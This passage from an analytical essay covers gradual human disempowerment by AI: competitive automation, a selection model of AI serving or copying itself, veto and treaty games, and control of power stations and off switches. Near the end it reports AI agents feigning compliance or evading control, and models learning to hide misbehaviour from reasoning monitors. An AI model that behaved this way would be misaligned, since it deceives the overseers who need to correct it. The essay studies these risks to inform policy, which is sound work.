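Andrew Critch told a more detailed story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In it, companies that adopt software to manage staff outcompete those that don't. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. These companies sell people cheap goods, so it is hard to prove in court that they have done harm. By the time people understand the danger, they depend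 on the companies too much to stop them, and the companies eventually use up resources that humans need to survive.

Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and then with banks that automate to keep up. The ending is the same each time because another company can replace any that drops out. The argument relies on examples and has an obvious gap, since a company whose AI did what shareholders wanted would keep serving them. But its board could order even an obedient AI to stop asking for approval because competitors' systems no longer did.

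The compounding in the wealth example also applies to companies. Suppose companies that require human sign-off produce 90% of an industry's output and grow by 3% a year, while the rest grow by 5%. The first group's share falls to 77% after 50 years and 57% after a century, even if no company changes its policy.

Human participation can also bring in enough to cover its cost. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) models competition between sets of institutional rules. It treats human oversight as a cost but allows complex oversight to earn more by improving cooperation. People also influence which agents stay in use. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that the selection pressure on agents depends partly on how quickly users discard them and developers replace them. Customers who refused to deal with unsupervised companies could reverse the growth rates in the example, as long as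 the companies still needed those customers.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows mathematically how companies could automate so much that they reduce their own profits. Suppose ten identical firms pay workers $100 for a task that AI can do for $30. Each automated task saves the firm $70 but costs the industry $35 in sales, because the displaced worker has less to spend. The firm bears only a tenth of that loss, or $3.50, so it gains $66.50 while the industry as a whole gains $35. If each further task is harder to automate, the firms do not automate everything, but they still automate 1.9 times as many tasks as would maximise their combined profits.

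Foresight doesn't help these firms, because each does better by automating, regardless of what the others do. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that firms would not keep to a voluntary agreement without outside enforcement, and that only a tax on each automated task would correct the problem. In the example, the tax would be $31.50, the part of the loss that falls on competitors. Their model assumes that firms need human customers. If agents became the main customers, firms would lose less by displacing workers, and this reason for restraint would weaken.

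*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that public institutions that see human judgement as an expensive bottleneck will gradually remove it. People keep the right to vote throughout, but they get less practice at using their judgement, which makes further delegation to AI look sensible.

### When selection favours helping people

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a formal model in which selection sometimes benefits people. Each family of AI systems divides its activity between serving people and copying itself. Serving people slightly slows its growth in normal times. But occasionally a fault in shared software or hardware hits the whole family at once, and people help to repair it. If people mostly repair systems that have served them, past service can save a family after a failure, so families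 that serve people can grow faster in the long run without intending to.

When repair is the only thing people offer, selection favours this share of service:

share = p ÷ c − (1 − p)(1 − s) ÷ r − (1 − p)(a ÷ h) ÷ r

Here p is the chance of a shared failure in each training cycle, and c is the fraction of its resources that a system gives up by serving people. People repair a system that served them with probability s and one that did not with probability 1 − s, and r is the difference, 2s − 1. The AI's own capacity for repair is a, and the human capacity is h. A result below zero counts as zero, and one above 100% counts as 100%. If p is 10% and c is 20%, the formula gives:

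| Accuracy of human repairs, s | AI's repair capacity relative to humans', a ÷ h | Share of service |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 50% |
| 90% | 0 | 39% |
| 90% | 0.2 | 16% |
| 90% | 0.4 | 0% |

In Lo and Zhao's simulations, people needed a share of at least 32%. In the third row, selection still favours some service, but if AI can outgrow people without their help, that service is too little to keep human numbers from eventually falling.

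The conditions that favour service can also disappear. AI families may invest in repairing themselves, or become so numerous that human repairers can help only a few. People may stop checking which systems deserve repair, since checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefit, including those who don't check.

Chance also matters. Lo and Zhao simulated 1,000 histories with the same starting point but different random failures. In 52% of them, service reached the level people needed within ten human generations. In one of these, five failures in the first generation held AI back while the human population grew. In a history with only one early failure, AI expanded faster and people declined towards extinction. These results give some support to Jedlička's complaint that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress.

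In the model, AI that could not repair itself at all never drove the human population to zero. As the human population fell, people could repair less AI, and further failures then reduced the AI population and the harm it did. But Lo and Zhao assume rather than measure how AI affects the size of the human population. They also don't model human influence, so even in their good outcomes, a growing population could have no say.

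### Two jurisdictions and a human veto

Governments compete too. In one version of Critch's story, some countries loosen their rules to attract automated companies, and stricter countries follow or lose importance. Argentina's bill for automated companies is an early attempt to attract such businesses.

Suppose two jurisdictions each decide whether to keep a human veto over important decisions by agents. Keeping it slows business but protects people. In this invented example, each cell gives A's payoff first, then B's:

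| | B keeps the veto | B drops the veto |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the veto** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A drops the veto** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by dropping the veto whether B keeps it (4 rather than 3) or drops it (2 rather than 1), and the same is true for B. This is another prisoner's dilemma, so both drop the veto and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both kept it.

Now suppose other countries restrict trade with any jurisdiction that drops the veto, at a cost to it of 2:

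| | B keeps the veto | B drops the veto |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the veto** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **A drops the veto** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Keeping the veto is now better whatever the other side does, by 3 to 2 or by 1 to 0. Any penalty above 1 would do this. If the penalty came from ten countries that each imposed a fifth of a point, at least six would have to take part. Even if all ten took part, they would need a better than even chance of noticing when a jurisdiction dropped the veto. Noticing could be difficult if a government kept the veto on paper but gave officials 500 decisions a day to approve.

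The two jurisdictions might both keep the veto without outside help if they faced the same choice every year and each threatened to drop it for good if the other did. A government that dropped the veto would gain 1 in the first year and lose 1 in every later year, which is worthwhile only if it values next year less than half as much as this year. The threat would fail if a single year without the veto gave a jurisdiction a lasting lead.

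### Rules that only humans can change

A constitution could reserve certain powers for people and let only human voters amend that clause. AgentCity similarly bars agents from changing its two upper levels of rules. Such a clause would prevent agents from voting themselves into power, but it would not stop them from persuading voters or officials. It would also need courts to enforce it, and those courts may come to rely on AI.

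Permanent rules can protect terrible wrongs. In 1861 the US Congress approved the Corwin Amendment, which would have barred any later amendment that let Congress abolish slavery in the states, but too few states ratified it. A permanent ban on rights for AI could do similar damage if some systems turned out to have interests of their own, because those systems would have no vote to change it.

Fixing who may change agents' political rights would be safer than fixing the rights themselves. A clause could reserve such changes to people while leaving them free to extend the rights. A high threshold for amendment protects mistakes as well as safeguards, because if changes need two-thirds of the vote, just over a third of voters can keep a bad rule in place. Making the clause expire unless voters renewed it would help to remove mistakes, but it would also give wealthy agents a known date to plan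 a campaign around.

### Rights granted in stages

A legislature could first let agents make small contracts, then let them own limited property, and extend their rights further if the results were good. It could reverse a stage that went badly, which matters when nobody has tried the arrangement before.

The power to reverse a right also makes the right less valuable. Suppose agents' property rights come up for review every five years, with a 10% chance of withdrawal each time. The rights would have a 35% chance of lasting 50 years. An agent that plans over decades would then have less reason to keep the peace, which is close to Salib and Goldstein's objection to protections that people can take back. Under Hanson's argument, if people seized agents' savings, everyone would learn that property was unsafe. The seizure would also wrong the agents if they had interests.

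A legislature could reduce these problems by stating the grounds for withdrawal in advance, having an independent court apply them, and letting agents keep what they had already earned. It could then bar an agent from new business without confiscating its savings. This would be less useful against an agent whose savings were the danger, so courts would still need the power to freeze assets in an emergency.

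Agents might also behave well only until they had secured the next stage. Lo and Zhao find that penalties encourage genuine service only within a certain range. If penalties are too weak, agents still benefit from acting selfishly, and if they are too strong, agents benefit more from looking compliant or evading control. They cite Baker and colleagues (2025), who penalised AI models for misbehaviour visible in their reasoning and found that the models learned to hide it under strong pressure. Even genuine service fades in Lo and Zhao's model if control ends and people stop rewarding it. Passing a trial period would therefore be weak evidence of how agents would behave once their rights were permanent.

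### Control of power stations and chip factories

Lo and Zhao's result about dependence gives people a reason to keep control of the machinery that agents need, including power stations, data centres and chip factories. Keeping control requires the skills to run and repair the equipment as well as legal ownership. Companies would save money by automating that work, so competition would push people out of it, as it does elsewhere. A law could require trained human crews, but customers or taxpayers would have to pay for them.

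An off switch is less useful once hospitals and food supplies depend on the machines it would turn off. People would hesitate to use it, and AI agents might expect that hesitation. Giving essential services separate power and computing would make the threat of a shutdown more believable.

Like the deterrents described earlier, the switch would let whoever controlled it threaten other people as well as agents. If agents had interests, switching them off could also be a grave wrong. Dividing control among several bodies and preserving agents' memories during a shutdown would reduce these dangers, though divided control could make an emergency shutdown too slow.

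### Treaties on market access

A treaty could supply the penalty in the two-jurisdiction game by closing members' markets to countries that dropped the human veto. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a precedent. It restricted trade in ozone-damaging chemicals with countries that had not joined, and every UN member state eventually ratified it. But inspectors can test a shipment for a chemical more easily than they can tell whether an official really considered a decision. Industry also developed substitutes for most of the chemicals, which made the protocol easier to comply with.

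The penalty would also weaken if automated economies came to need foreign customers less. If it started at 2 and shrank by 5% a year, it would fall below 1 after 14 years, and dropping the veto would again be worthwhile. A treaty would therefore do the most good early, while automated companies still wanted access to human markets.

Large economies could abuse such a treaty to impose their own rules on smaller ones, or to punish a country that gave agents rights for good moral reasons. A narrow treaty would limit this danger. It could require members to preserve people's power to reverse important decisions, but leave each country to choose which rights to grant its agents. Members could then compare the results and revise the treaty at fixed intervals, though each revision would give countries that wanted to drop this requirement another chance to weaken it.
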